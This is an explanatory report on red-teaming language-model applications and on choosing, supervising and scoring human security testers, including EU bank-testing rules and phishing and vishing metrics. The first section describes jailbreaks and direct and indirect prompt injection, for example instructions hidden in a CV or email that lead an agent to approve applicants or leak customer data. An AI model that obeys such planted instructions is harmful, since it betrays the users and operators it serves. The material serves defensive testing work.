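# Red-teaming language-model applications: what skills testers need and how their expertise changes the results

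## What is tested and which skills testers may need

Red teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs attack a system to find its faults before others do. The US military used the term as early as the 1960s for teams that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, and computer security later adopted it (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). Red teams now also test language-model applications, such as customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and programs that sort a company's email. These products combine a language model with instructions, filters, documents and any tools the model can operate. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one small piece (a token) at a time.

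Some of the people who attack these products are software-security specialists, some practise social engineering (getting a person to disclose something or take an action by deception or influence), and some know the product's subject. An organisation that hires testers has to decide which of these backgrounds it needs, and then how much to trust a test in which they found very little.

### The parts of an application and who can reach them

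A fictional bank's support assistant reads customers' emails, searches the bank's policy documents and can issue refunds of up to £200 without staff approval. The customer sees only a chat window. The bank's developers have also written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that describes the assistant's job and its limits. When a customer writes in, ordinary software looks up the relevant emails and policy passages and combines them with the system prompt and the customer's message into one long text, which the model continues. If the continuation contains a refund order in the right format, other software carries it out and adds the result to the text for the next round. Developers call a model that uses tools in a loop like this an agent. Filters may check the model's input and output.

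The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attackers by what they control. Applied to the bank, its scheme looks roughly like this:

| Part of the application | What the attacker needs | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and conversation | The ability to send messages | Any customer with the chat window open |
| Emails, documents and web pages that the model reads | The ability to alter something the model will read | Anyone who can email the bank |
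| Tools and other software that acts on the output | Influence over what the model writes | An attacker who gets the model to write a refund order |
| Filters | Text that the filter misclassifies | A customer who words a request so that the filter passes it |
| The model itself | Control of training data or of the model's parameters | Mostly a matter for the company that supplies the model |

Everything in the second row ends up in the same text as the bank's own instructions, which causes most of the problems. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the problem with an older flaw. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by passing the user's input in a way that the database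 engine never interprets as a command. A language model does not separate instructions from data in this way, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the newer flaw, and advises designers to limit the damage instead. One rule he passes on is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The bank's assistant breaks this rule by design, because it reads email from anyone and can pay out money.

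### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is input that makes a model give content or help that its makers intend it to refuse. For example, they might train a model not to insult people, but a user could still get a page of insults about his brother by asking for them as a pirate's lines in a play.

A direct prompt injection is a user's own message that makes the model disobey the application's instructions. For example, a cooking assistant told to discuss only food might write a poem about trains because the user claimed that the food rule no longer applies. The poem is harmless, and the same model would write one in another product, but it is a fault here because the user overrode the developer's instructions.

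In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, email or document, and may never open the application. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV instructing the recruiter's screening model to approve it.

Sources differ on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a software-security foundation's list of the main risks in language-model applications, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. NIST groups jailbreaks and direct prompt injections under direct prompting attacks, but notes that a jailbreak can also be indirect. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, objects to combining the two and wrote that they "are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024). By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus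 Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires a developer's trusted text to be joined to somebody else's untrusted text, while a jailbreak targets the safety filters built into the model. His distinction is more useful to testers because it shows who has to fix the problem. The model's supplier has to fix the jailbreak that produces the pirate's insults, while the firm that assembled the screening tool has to fix the injection that wins the CV's sender an interview.

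Success rates also differ by the attacker's route. In March and April 2025, the company Gray Swan AI ran a public contest, with the UK AI Security Institute among its sponsors, in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. For forbidden actions taken with tools, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. The totals are not strictly comparable because one of the four categories of goal has no indirect figure, but indirect attacks succeeded more often in the other three. The models are now old and the percentages will not apply to current ones, but they still give the bank good reason to worry about attacks through its inbox at least as much as those through its chat window.

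### Four abilities

Persuasion skill is the ability to get a model to comply through wording, framing, roles and the course of a conversation. Testers use it to find faults in how the model responds to requests. For example, an assistant may refuse a refund when a customer asks bluntly but grant it after ten polite messages. A tester without this skill may record a pass after the first refusal. NIST lists role-play and instructions about tone among the manual methods of jailbreaking, and describes Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless-looking messages and escalates.

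Charm that works on people may not work on models. Willison (2026) summarises an experiment by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who took injected text that resembled a model's own internal reasoning and reworded it to reduce the resemblance. A human reader would say the two versions meant the same thing, but average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. So wording can matter a great deal, though a good understanding of people would not have helped a tester spot that difference.

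Technical skill is the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in data flows, permissions, tools, filters and input formats. A tester with this skill will ask how the £200 limit is enforced. One successful injection can remove a limit that is written only in the system prompt, but if the payment software enforces it, a payment above the limit fails whatever the model outputs. The same tester looks for places where outsiders' text gets in and customers' data could get out. NIST describes attacks in which instructions are hidden in invisible parts of a document, encoded, or split between several sources. It also describes leaks in which the model sends private data to a web address the attacker controls. Testers without technical skill tend to stay in the chat window, which is less productive according to the contest's figures. Experience elsewhere in security doesn't guarantee the skill. David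 C has noticed that many professionals with web-application experience misunderstand prompt injection because they assume it works like SQL injection.

Domain knowledge is knowledge of the application's subject that lets a tester recognise a harmful or false answer. If a bank's assistant tells a customer that she has 90 days to dispute a card payment when the limit is 60, only someone who knows the rule will notice the error in an otherwise fluent and courteous reply.

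Such knowledge may also guide testers towards faults worth looking for. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, five at AI companies and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. Crowdsourced testers had limited time and typically stayed with risks where harmful outputs were easy to produce, which may have left more complicated risks untested. Hand-picked experts chose different risks and explored them in more detail. But the experts also had looser time limits, and some used versions of the model without safeguards, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of their knowledge.

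The fourth ability is judging whether an output is a real failure. A tester who lacks it will report false failures and overlook some real ones. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined 160 supposedly harmful test prompts from an earlier study. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which does not violate any provider's rules under any reasonable reading. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged one a clear breach of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. The earlier study had interpreted success rates above 80% in that category, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as a sign that OpenAI's prohibition was failing.

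Even small judging errors can greatly inflate the measured failure rate when real failures are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the true failure rate, *t* is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of sound outputs that it wrongly flags. Suppose the bank's assistant truly fails in 2% of attempts, and the judge catches 90% of those failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other attempts. The expected measured rate is then 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the reported failures are false alarms.

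People sometimes disagree about what rule a model is supposed to have broken. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, including Claude Fable 5. Anthropic understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, and cut off all customers to comply. Katie Moussouris, who heads the firm Luta Security, assessed the jailbreak report at Anthropic's request. In posts quoted by Willison, she said the researchers had given the model insecure code. It refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and the researchers then turned the repairs into test scripts, partly by hand. Moussouris said the model had worked as intended, and Willison agreed. Repairing code is what a coding model is for, but the refusal shows that the model's makers had restricted some closely related requests. Skill at attacking models is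 not enough to determine exactly which requests they meant to restrict.

### Five goals against the bank's assistant

Testers work from scenarios because an instruction such as "attack the assistant" is too vague to score. Each scenario defines one attack goal, its setting, and a rule for what counts as success. The Gray Swan contest had 44 scenarios, covering leaks of private information, unauthorised objectives, prohibited content and prohibited actions. Five similar goals would suit the bank.

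| Attack goal | Kind of attack | Abilities it mainly calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Win a refund that policy does not allow, by conversation alone | Direct prompt injection | Persuasion skill to get it, domain knowledge to know that policy forbids it |
| Get more than £200 paid out, for instance by splitting one claim into several | Direct prompt injection, or plain misuse of the refund tool | Technical skill, domain knowledge |
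| Have another customer's details sent out, through instructions hidden in an email | Indirect prompt injection | Technical skill, judgement |
| Obtain a scam message in the bank's name | Jailbreak | Persuasion skill, judgement |
| Draw out a false statement of the bank's rules | Often none, since an ordinary question may do | Domain knowledge, judgement |

The last column is debatable, since a persuasive person might achieve the second goal without knowing anything about software. The third row includes judgement because a model can invent a name, an address and a balance, and a tester who does not check them against the bank's records will report a leak that never happened. No single tester needs all four abilities, so staffing the test mostly means assembling a team that covers them.

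### What a low success rate can mean

Testers usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by a stated count, such as attempts, submissions or scenarios. Readers need to know which count was used, because the same attacks can produce very different rates. In the month-long Gray Swan contest, over 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports 12.7% for the same contest, counting by user session. Counting by target behaviour gives 100%, because every model failed repeatedly on every behaviour the organisers set.

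Repeated tries also raise the measured success rate. If an attack works one time in a hundred and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten tries and 95% for three hundred. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 prompts mentioned above, unaltered, to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a setting that makes the output highly random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply counted as a success. The earlier study reported 31% for single tries on that model, and below 60% for most of the jailbreak methods it tested on Llama 2 with about 50 tries each. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, someone who saw only the 83% might have attributed it to the tester's expertise rather than to repeated tries.

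An attack success rate depends on both the system and the attackers' skill, time, tools and information. Suppose one team gets 2 of 100 attempts past the bank's assistant, and a second team, with the same hours and access, gets 20 past the same version. Chance aside, the 18-point gap is tester effect, the part of a difference between results that comes from who did the testing. If the bank had hired only the first team, it would have seen a 2% rate without knowing whether the assistant was well built or the testers were weak. NIST similarly warns that evaluations in general "may underestimate vulnerabilities accessible to actors with more time, resourcing, or luck". A high rate is easier to interpret because, provided the successes are real, it shows that attackers can get past the system. To begin to tell whether a low rate reflects a strong system or weak testers, the bank needs a second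 team to test the same system, or the same team to test a second system.

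## How security teams select and train their testers

Large financial firms in the European Union already choose their security testers under detailed rules. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some of these firms, including the biggest banks, to undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target that firm and attack the live systems it runs its business on.

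*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the exact requirements for testers. The European Commission modelled it on TIBER-EU, a testing framework from the European Central Bank (ECB). Firms can use the ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) for voluntary tests or as operational guidance for the tests that DORA requires. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025), which replaced its *Services Procurement Guidelines* (2018), gives advice on hiring.

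An ordinary penetration test looks for technical weaknesses, often in a single system. A threat-led test also covers the firm's staff and procedures, so the testers might trick an employee into giving them a password, use it to enter the network and then look for a way to the payment system. The ECB warns firms not to confuse the two services when hiring testers.

### Roles and experience

A small control team, made up mainly of the bank's own staff, manages the test. It keeps the test secret from the blue team, which defends the bank's systems, because defenders who expected an attack would be unusually alert. An outside threat intelligence provider typically spends about four weeks researching who might attack the bank and how. The red team then plans and carries out the attacks. Test managers from the supervising authority follow the whole process.

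The Commission sets these minimums for outside providers:

| Requirement | Threat intelligence provider | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Size of team | A manager and one other member | A manager and two testers |
| Manager's experience | 5 years in threat intelligence | 5 years in penetration testing and red-team testing |
| Other members' experience | 2 years in threat intelligence | 2 years each in penetration testing and red-team testing |
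| Earlier assignments, counted across the team | 3 | 5 |
| References from earlier assignments | 3 | 5 |

These minimums don't guarantee an experienced team. The red team's members need five earlier assignments between them, so an experienced manager could supply most of the total. The ECB requires the five references from the company, and the people who earned them may have left. It also suggests more probing interview questions, such as who exactly will do the work and whether the manager can give three references for similar tests, including at least one as manager or deputy.

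The red team must also know the bank's business and have a broad range of skills. The Commission's list includes reconnaissance, exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a flaw), physical break-ins, social engineering and clear reporting. The Commission sets no minimum number of years for social engineering specifically, so three people who had spent their careers attacking software could meet the experience thresholds with very little practice at it.

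The ECB lets testers bring in a specialist if they need help with an unusual system, as long as they first consult the test manager and the head of the control team. The specialist must pass a background check but doesn't need a minimum amount of experience.

A bank can also use its own employees if the authority approves. The team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom must have worked for the bank or its group's technology provider for the past 12 months. Every third test requires external testers, and a team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal. The ECB argues that outsiders bring a fresh perspective and are likely to have more up-to-date skills. It also strongly recommends using a new provider for every test, because new people bring different methods.

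The thresholds are matters of judgement. The Dutch central bank's *Service procurement guidelines for ART*, another type of red-team test, call for a threat intelligence manager with "ideally three years" of experience, compared with five under TIBER-EU.

### References, certificates and background checks

Before signing a contract, the bank collects the testers' CVs, copies of their certificates and proof of insurance against misconduct and negligence. It also checks for conflicts of interest. For example, the testers must not work for a provider that is also defending the bank's systems. One company may supply both the threat intelligence and the red team, but only if it uses separate staff for each.

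The ECB expects providers to check testers' backgrounds before employing them, as far as national law allows. Testers may see passwords and confidential data, so the bank needs to trust both their honesty and their ability.

The bank then shows its evidence to the test managers, and it cannot sign the contract if the authority decides that the testers do not meet the requirements. In exceptional circumstances, the European Commission allows a bank to hire testers who do not meet one or more requirements, but the bank must take measures against the extra risk and record those measures.

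The ECB does not recommend particular certificates, because those available change over time and vary between markets. Instead, it explains how to judge them. Some exams consist only of multiple-choice questions, while others make candidates carry out technical tasks in a lab. Candidates can get help from a colleague if nobody supervises the exam, and the answers to some exams are easy to find online. Some certificates never expire, even though the exam may have changed since the candidate took it.

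For these reasons, the ECB tells banks not to rely on certificates alone and to ask testers about their knowledge and experience. It suggests asking whether they can demonstrate weaknesses they found in similar systems, provide a sample report, and explain how they look for unknown flaws by hand instead of running a standard set of tools. The answers are closer to the actual work than an exam result. But candidates choose which examples to show, and a bank that sees only successes cannot tell how often they failed.

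### Rules of engagement and supervision

Because the testers attack live systems, a mistake could stop payments or corrupt data. The Commission forbids them to destroy equipment without authorisation, make uncontrolled changes to systems or data, deliberately interrupt critical functions, bring systems outside the agreed scope into the test, or disclose results without permission. When they finish, they must remove any malware and backdoors they installed and securely delete the passwords they obtained.

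The control team chooses at least three scenarios, and the testers' plan needs approval from both the control team and the authority. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, during which the testers report their progress at least weekly. The head of the control team can suspend the test if it puts data or critical functions at risk.

The control team can give testers who get stuck a "leg-up", such as information or access to an internal network, so that they can continue with the next part of the attack. This makes good use of limited time, but it makes the testers' ability harder to judge. A team that was given a login may reach the same payment system as a team that broke in unaided, but it has not shown that it could break into the network itself.

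The testers have four weeks after the attack phase to submit their report. Within ten weeks, they and the blue team go through the attack again, with each side explaining what it did. The testers can learn which of their actions the defenders noticed, and the bank can examine ideas there was no time to try.

Tests that target people need additional limits. *How to Integrate Social Engineering into an Information Security Assessment* warns that a tester can easily push an employee too far on the phone or ask an overly personal question in a phishing campaign (a set of deceptive emails). A weekly report comes too late to prevent either, so the client and the testers should agree on the limits beforehand, and a supervisor should ideally listen to a new tester's calls.

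### How social engineers prepare

Official guidance has offered less on social engineering. Archibald and Renaud (2019), in *Refining the PoinTER human firewall pentesting*, noted that even the penetration-testing guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave no advice on how to test people. Practitioners give more detail.

*Interpersonal dimensions of information security* (Pimentel, 2022) draws on interviews with 54 social engineers, security auditors and IT professionals, 37 of whom had practised social engineering. *Executing Effective Social Engineering Penetration Tests* (Steinmetz, 2023) also draws on 54 interviews with people in these occupations, and examines how to measure such tests and how testers should treat clients and their employees. Steinmetz supervised Pimentel's dissertation, and the two appear to have used the same interviews, so any agreement between them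 is not independent confirmation.

Preparation begins with research into the organisation and its staff. In a threat-led test, the threat intelligence provider does much of this, including identifying employees an attacker could use. One of Pimentel's interviewees, whom she calls Gerald, found that a company had ties to a charity and sent the company's employees a phishing email in the charity's name around the holidays. The approach was effective, but he felt bad about using it because he thought anyone would have clicked.

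The tester then develops a pretext, the false identity and story that make a request seem legitimate. Patrick, another interviewee, researched his persona in more detail than a call was likely to require, which helped him stay in character. Edna believed that people would not expect a woman to work in IT, so she usually posed as an auditor. A pretext has to suit the person using it, so a team of very similar people may have fewer convincing ones to choose from.

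In an undated article for the security company Social-Engineer, LLC, one of its full-time callers explains how acting experience helped with vishing, which is social engineering by telephone. The caller invents a character who can answer simple questions about their job and manager, and who has a reason for needing the information and for not already having it. When the caller didn't prepare because they expected nobody to answer, the employees who did pick up noticed the lack of focus and often cut the conversation short.

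Some of Pimentel's interviewees practised by trying to learn a particular fact from strangers in conversation, and others took improvisation classes. The caller also recommends improvisation, and says acting taught them to listen for changes in a person's voice. Early in the job, the caller noticed that some people spoke much more quietly as they gave out information, and learned to put them at ease before asking for more.

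This description of a useful skill is believable, but it comes from one person. The caller's employer offers training in social engineering, and the article promotes the employer's conference. The article does not compare callers who have acted with callers who have not, and an actor who was bad at vishing would be unlikely to write about it.

First attempts can go badly even when the tester has potential. Claire told Pimentel that the first time she tried to get into a building, she was so nervous that she stammered, convinced nobody and vomited afterwards. She was much more confident the second time. A client who had seen only her first attempt might have concluded that its staff were hard to fool. A more experienced colleague who listens to a beginner's calls, or goes along on a visit, can tell whether an employee was careful or the tester was unconvincing.

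Beginners can also learn from watching a colleague handle trouble. A security guard once found Zeke, another interviewee, and his partner inside a client's building at two in the morning. The partner apologised for the slow internet and said they had been repairing the servers. The guard accepted this and remembered the internet being slow.

### Nerves, boredom and guilt

Most of the people Pimentel interviewed felt anxious before a social engineering attempt, even when the client had authorised it and they would suffer no consequences if it failed. For many, the anxiety turned into excitement once the conversation was under way, and then into relief, satisfaction, frustration or guilt. *Enacting social engineering* (Pimentel and Steinmetz, 2021) describes this as tension building and then resolving.

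The feelings were usually weakest with email, stronger with telephone calls and strongest face to face. Someone who writes excellent phishing emails may therefore freeze at a reception desk, so a bank that needs both abilities should check for both.

Testers need ways to keep these emotions from showing. Ida explained that if she was posing as a bored employee, she had to look bored while full of adrenaline. Robert would make two or three calls in a row, but after a tense one he had to get up, walk around and shake his hands. Scheduling his calls back to back might lower his success rate even if the employees were no more careful than usual.

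Long experience removes some of the fear, but it can make the work dull. August said he sometimes became numb after using a method many times and knowing it would work. Nervous testers often reused a familiar pretext because it made them feel secure, while Zeb got bored of posing as IT staff and looked for new ideas. A tester who always uses the same pretext can only show the client how employees respond to that pretext.

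Testers also have to cope with having deceived people. During one audit, Zeke sent a phishing email that offered free iPhones. An employee replied that her daughter was in hospital with cancer and that the phone would make a great Christmas present, one she could not have afforded. Zeke bought an iPhone and sent it to her.

Some interviewees thought of their targets as opponents to beat, while others saw them as vulnerable people who needed help. Muriel was pleased when employees caught her, because it meant that the client had good security. Zeb usually told the person he had deceived what had happened and how to avoid it next time. In a threat-led test he would have to wait, because telling one employee could reveal an operation that still had weeks to run. The team therefore has to settle at the debriefing who will speak to the employees and when, and testers can also use it to discuss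 calls that troubled them.

Pimentel's findings come from interviews with people recruited at professional conferences, by calling security companies and through referrals. All were based in English-speaking countries, mostly the United States, and none worked in organised crime. The project ran from 2016 to 2019. Pimentel acknowledges that a sample like this cannot show how common an experience is. The interviews also recorded what people believed about their own success but did not measure it. Several credited their confidence, but their success may have made them confident.

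### Do certificates and experience predict findings?

There is little evidence that experienced testers find more faults. The ECB says its strict requirements are meant to reduce risk, including the risk that inexperienced testers will harm the bank. That is a good reason to use experienced people on live systems, but it does not show that they find more faults. A tester with ten years' experience might be very unlikely to crash a payment system and still miss a weakness that a newcomer would notice. Pimentel's interviewees said that practice made them more confident and less anxious, but that does not show that they found more faults either.

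A proper comparison would give many testers the same system, with the same access, time and help. They would work separately, and someone would check every reported fault by the same standard. Researchers could then see whether testers with certificates or more years of experience found more faults, or more serious ones.

Which faults each person found would also matter. Suppose two testers examine identical copies of a system with ten known faults. One has eight years' experience and finds six of them, while the other has two years' experience and finds five. If three faults are on both lists, the pair have found eight, two more than the experienced tester found alone. The result is also weak evidence about experience in general, because two people with eight years each might differ by just as much.

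Ordinary bank tests cannot easily provide this comparison. If a bank follows the ECB's advice and changes its provider each time, the new team attacks a system that the bank has probably repaired since the last test, and the scenarios and leg-ups may differ too. Official tests also include few beginners, because the rules normally exclude anyone with less than two years' experience. Results from different banks would help, but providers may use TIBER-EU information only for the purpose for which they received it, so they cannot simply pool their records to find out which testers do best.

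## How social-engineering tests are scored

Even if banks could pool their testers' records, they would still have to agree on what counts as a success, and each of the usual measures leaves something out. One tester might count every employee who clicks a link in a deceptive email, while another counts only those who type in a password.

| Measure | What the tester counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
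| Click rate | People who click, out of everyone sent the message | Whether the others saw the message, and what happened after the click |
| Credential entry | People who submit a login on a fake page | Whether the login was real |
| Reporting rate | People who report the message, out of everyone sent it | People who recognised it and just deleted it |
| Time to first report | Minutes from sending to the first report | Whether anyone acted on the report |
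| Disclosure per call | Calls in which an employee reveals the requested fact, out of all calls | How sensitive the fact was, and how many calls anyone answered |
| Objectives reached | Agreed goals that the tester achieved | Failed attempts, and any help along the way |

### Clicks, passwords and reports

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, measured how employees at one large company responded to simulated phishing. Over 15 months, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. They clicked on 5.67% of the emails and did something dangerous, such as submitting a password or enabling macros (small programs inside a document), in response to 4.14%. Counted by person, however, 25% did something dangerous at least once and 32% clicked at least once, so the company could have truthfully reported its click rate as either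 6% or 32%.

At a click rate of 5.67% per email, about 37% of employees would have clicked on at least one of the eight emails if all had been equally likely to click. The actual figure was lower because some people clicked repeatedly. One employee fell for six of the emails.

The company did not check the passwords, so an employee who saw through the trick and typed nonsense still counted as a victim. It also did not record who opened the emails. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at a large US university clicked on 12.47% of simulated phishing emails and, in the campaigns that tracked opening, opened only 35%. The two figures cover different sets of campaigns, but the click rate among people who opened the email was probably much higher than 12%.

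Reporting rates can understate how many employees recognise a phishing email, because some may assume that a colleague will report it, as *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* (2021) points out. People can also click first and report afterwards, so a test can count the same person as both a failure and a success. Lain and colleagues found that, among employees who did something dangerous and saw no training page, 6% reported the email immediately.

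About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email. From this, Lain and colleagues estimated that an attack on 100 employees would produce between 8 and 25 reports, with one very likely in the first five minutes. If each report independently has a 10% chance of arriving that quickly, the chance of at least one is 93% with 25 reports, which seems to fit their estimate, but only 57% with eight. A tester who emails more people will therefore usually get a faster first report, even if the employees are no more alert.

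### Two hundred calls

Suppose a tester phones the bank 200 times to ask employees which security software their computers run. Employees answer 60 of the calls and name the software in 18. The disclosure rate is 9% of all calls, or 30% of answered calls.

The disclosure rate per call depends partly on the phone list. With better phone numbers, the tester might get 100 answers and 30 disclosures from 200 calls, which would raise the rate to 15% of all calls but leave it at 30% of answered calls. Finding good phone numbers is part of the tester's job, so the bank should ask for both rates.

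An easier pretext could raise both rates. Suppose the tester first poses as an auditor whom nobody is expecting, then makes another 200 calls as a technician following up a network failure that the bank announced that morning. Again 60 employees answer, but now 27 reveal the name. The rates rise to 13.5% of all calls and 45% of answered calls, although the tester is no better on the phone. Some of the improvement reflects skill if the tester discovered the network failure through research, but not if the bank supplied the story.

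The samples are also small enough for chance to matter. With 18 disclosures in 60 answered calls, the 95% confidence interval for the true disclosure rate is about 20% to 43%.

An employee who discloses information may also respond well afterwards. Wintermeyer's *Vishing* describes a call to a Southwest Airlines employee during the 2025 vishing contest at DEF CON. The employee answered several questions freely, then became suspicious and hung up. The organisers learned the next day that he had raised the alarm himself. His call would raise the tester's disclosure rate, even though the airline's security team had reason to be pleased that he reported it.

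### Points in vishing contests

Contests award points for obtaining facts from a list, known as flags, instead of using a single disclosure rate. At DEF CON, contestants research a company in advance and then phone its employees from a soundproof booth (McKay, 2024, *DEF CON’s ‘vishing’ competition shows off social engineering tricks*). They might ask which antivirus software the staff use or how they lock up at night. In an earlier DEF CON contest, more sensitive flags earned more points, according to The Daily Dot.

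The rules of a Canadian contest, published by Hackfest (2025), give half a point for each flag found in public sources and a full point for each one obtained by phone. The written report also gets a score for quality. Contestants have 25 minutes for their calls, and the clock stops for up to five minutes while they are on hold. Each flag scores only once, even if several employees reveal the same fact.

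All contestants research the same company in the first round "to ensure fairness", but each phones a different company, so the research scores are easier to compare than the call scores. A contestant who gets eight flags from a retailer with talkative staff may be a worse caller than one who gets five from a bank with cautious staff.

At DEF CON in 2025, eleven teams each had 22 minutes to make their calls. A three-person jury scored both their research and their calls, and gave extra points for good costumes. Wintermeyer estimates that about 30% of the calls ended quickly and gained nothing. Some teams had done weak research and ended up on hold or reached voicemail. A better-prepared caller identified a fast-food branch by its number and said it had run out of cheese. This was convincing because the chain used branch numbers internally and often ran out of cheese.

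Knowing the scoring system can also raise a contestant's score without making them more persuasive. According to Podbay's notes for an interview with a contest winner, she hadn't understood in her first competition that she could repeat flags.

The DEF CON rules forbid contestants from asking for passwords, frightening people or posing as the police. These limits are sensible when the employees haven't agreed to take part, but criminals ignore them. Someone who wins under these rules is good at friendly deception, but might be better or worse at other kinds.

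### How hard was the message to spot?

Click rates also depend on how convincing the email is. A NIST presentation shows ten click rates, ranging from 3.2% to 49.3%, to illustrate why they need context. To provide that context, NIST created the Phish Scale, a method of rating how difficult a phishing email is for people to detect. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains the method in full.

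The scorer first counts the cues in the email, such as spelling mistakes, links that hide their true address, and offers that are too good to be true. There are 23 kinds of cue, and every instance counts, so five spelling mistakes add five to the total. An email with up to 8 cues has "few", one with 9 to 14 has "some", and one with 15 or more has "many".

The scorer then rates how well the email's story fits the recipients, which the guide calls premise alignment. Five elements each get an even number from 0 to 8:

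- *P*: how closely the email imitates a workplace process
- *R*: how relevant it is to the recipients' work
- *E*: how well it matches current events
- *C*: how worried recipients would be about ignoring it
- *T*: how much training or warning they have had about such emails

The rating is *P* + *R* + *E* + *C* − *T*, which can range from −8 to 32. A rating of 10 or below is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or above is strong. The two results together give the difficulty:

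| Cues | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| Many | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

Suppose an email tells the bank's branch staff to confirm their shifts on a new website. It has ten cues and scores 6, 6, 4 and 4 on the first four elements. The staff have had little relevant training, so *T* is 2 and the rating is 18, which makes the email very difficult to detect. If the bank then warns everyone about fake shift emails, *T* might rise to 8. The rating would then fall to 12, and the same email would be only moderately difficult to detect.

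The scale is useful for interpreting unexpected results. Dawkins and Jacobs suggest that employees may need more or different training if many of them click on an email in the least difficult category. But the scores depend on judgement, and some of the rules conflict. Imitating a work process counts as a cue, which makes an email easier to detect, but it also raises the alignment rating, which makes the email harder to detect. Urgency also counts as a cue, although it may be why someone clicks.

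NIST also fitted the scale to past results. According to *Phishing difficulty explained*, by the security company CybSafe, NIST worked backwards from click rates to the factors behind them. A good match with those click rates would therefore be weak evidence that the scale can predict new ones.

The Phish Scale is less suitable for comparing testers. A skilled tester may write an email with few cues and a story that closely fits the bank, which the scale will rate as hard to detect. If the bank then adjusts the click rate for difficulty, it removes much of the tester's contribution.

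### Separating the message from the target

Field experiments can show how much of a click rate comes from the message and how much from the people who receive it. Lain and colleagues sent everyone in their experiment the same eight emails, randomizing the order of the first six and, separately, of the last two. The most reported email received 2,538 reports and the least reported received 832.

The company also randomly assigned employees to see no warning, a short warning or a detailed warning above the simulated emails. The three groups were almost equal in size. Employees who saw no warning clicked 3,964 times, or on about 10% of the emails. Those who saw the short warning clicked 1,427 times and those who saw the detailed one 1,289 times, or on between 3% and 4% of the emails. The same emails would therefore have made a tester look about three times as successful against employees who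 saw no warning as against those who saw one.

The effect may be smaller in normal use. The company put these warnings on its simulated emails but not on other suspicious ones, so employees could have learned to associate them with tests.

Employees assigned to training did worse than those who were not. Half the employees were assigned to see a training page whenever they fell for an email, and the other half saw nothing. The training group clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the control group, and did something dangerous 2,730 times, against 2,155. False confidence is one possible explanation, because 43% of employees who remembered the page and answered a later questionnaire said it had made them feel safe. However, only 151 people completed the questionnaire. Reading the training page was also voluntary, so the experiment does not show that compulsory training would fail.

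Even when click rates fall over a series of tests, employees may not have learned to recognise phishing. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) points out that failing a test can make people more vigilant for a short time, whatever the training page contains.

Hydari and colleagues examined differences between employees in a preprint covering 19,341 university staff and 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. The researchers used statistical models to separate the effect of the earlier click and the training page it triggered from lasting differences between people. They estimated that the click and training accounted for 1.4 to 7.1 points of the 11-point gap.

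They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects who the employees are. That fits the lower estimate well, but the higher one would still account for about two thirds of the raw gap. The university also didn't assign clicks at random, so the result depends on the models in a way that the warning experiment does not. Either way, two equally good testers could get different click rates because one was given more habitual clickers.

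### Human and AI deception

Studies that compare human and AI attackers vary who sends the message. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports click rates of 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails with human help, compared with 12% for the control group.

The gap between 12% and 54% reflects differences in the emails more than differences in who wrote them. About 40% of people in both AI groups said that personalisation made them trust the message more, compared with about 20% in the human-expert group and nobody in the control group. The matching rates of 54% suggest that the AI did about as well as the experts, but a test with small groups could miss a large difference. In a group of 25, for example, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35%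 to 72%.

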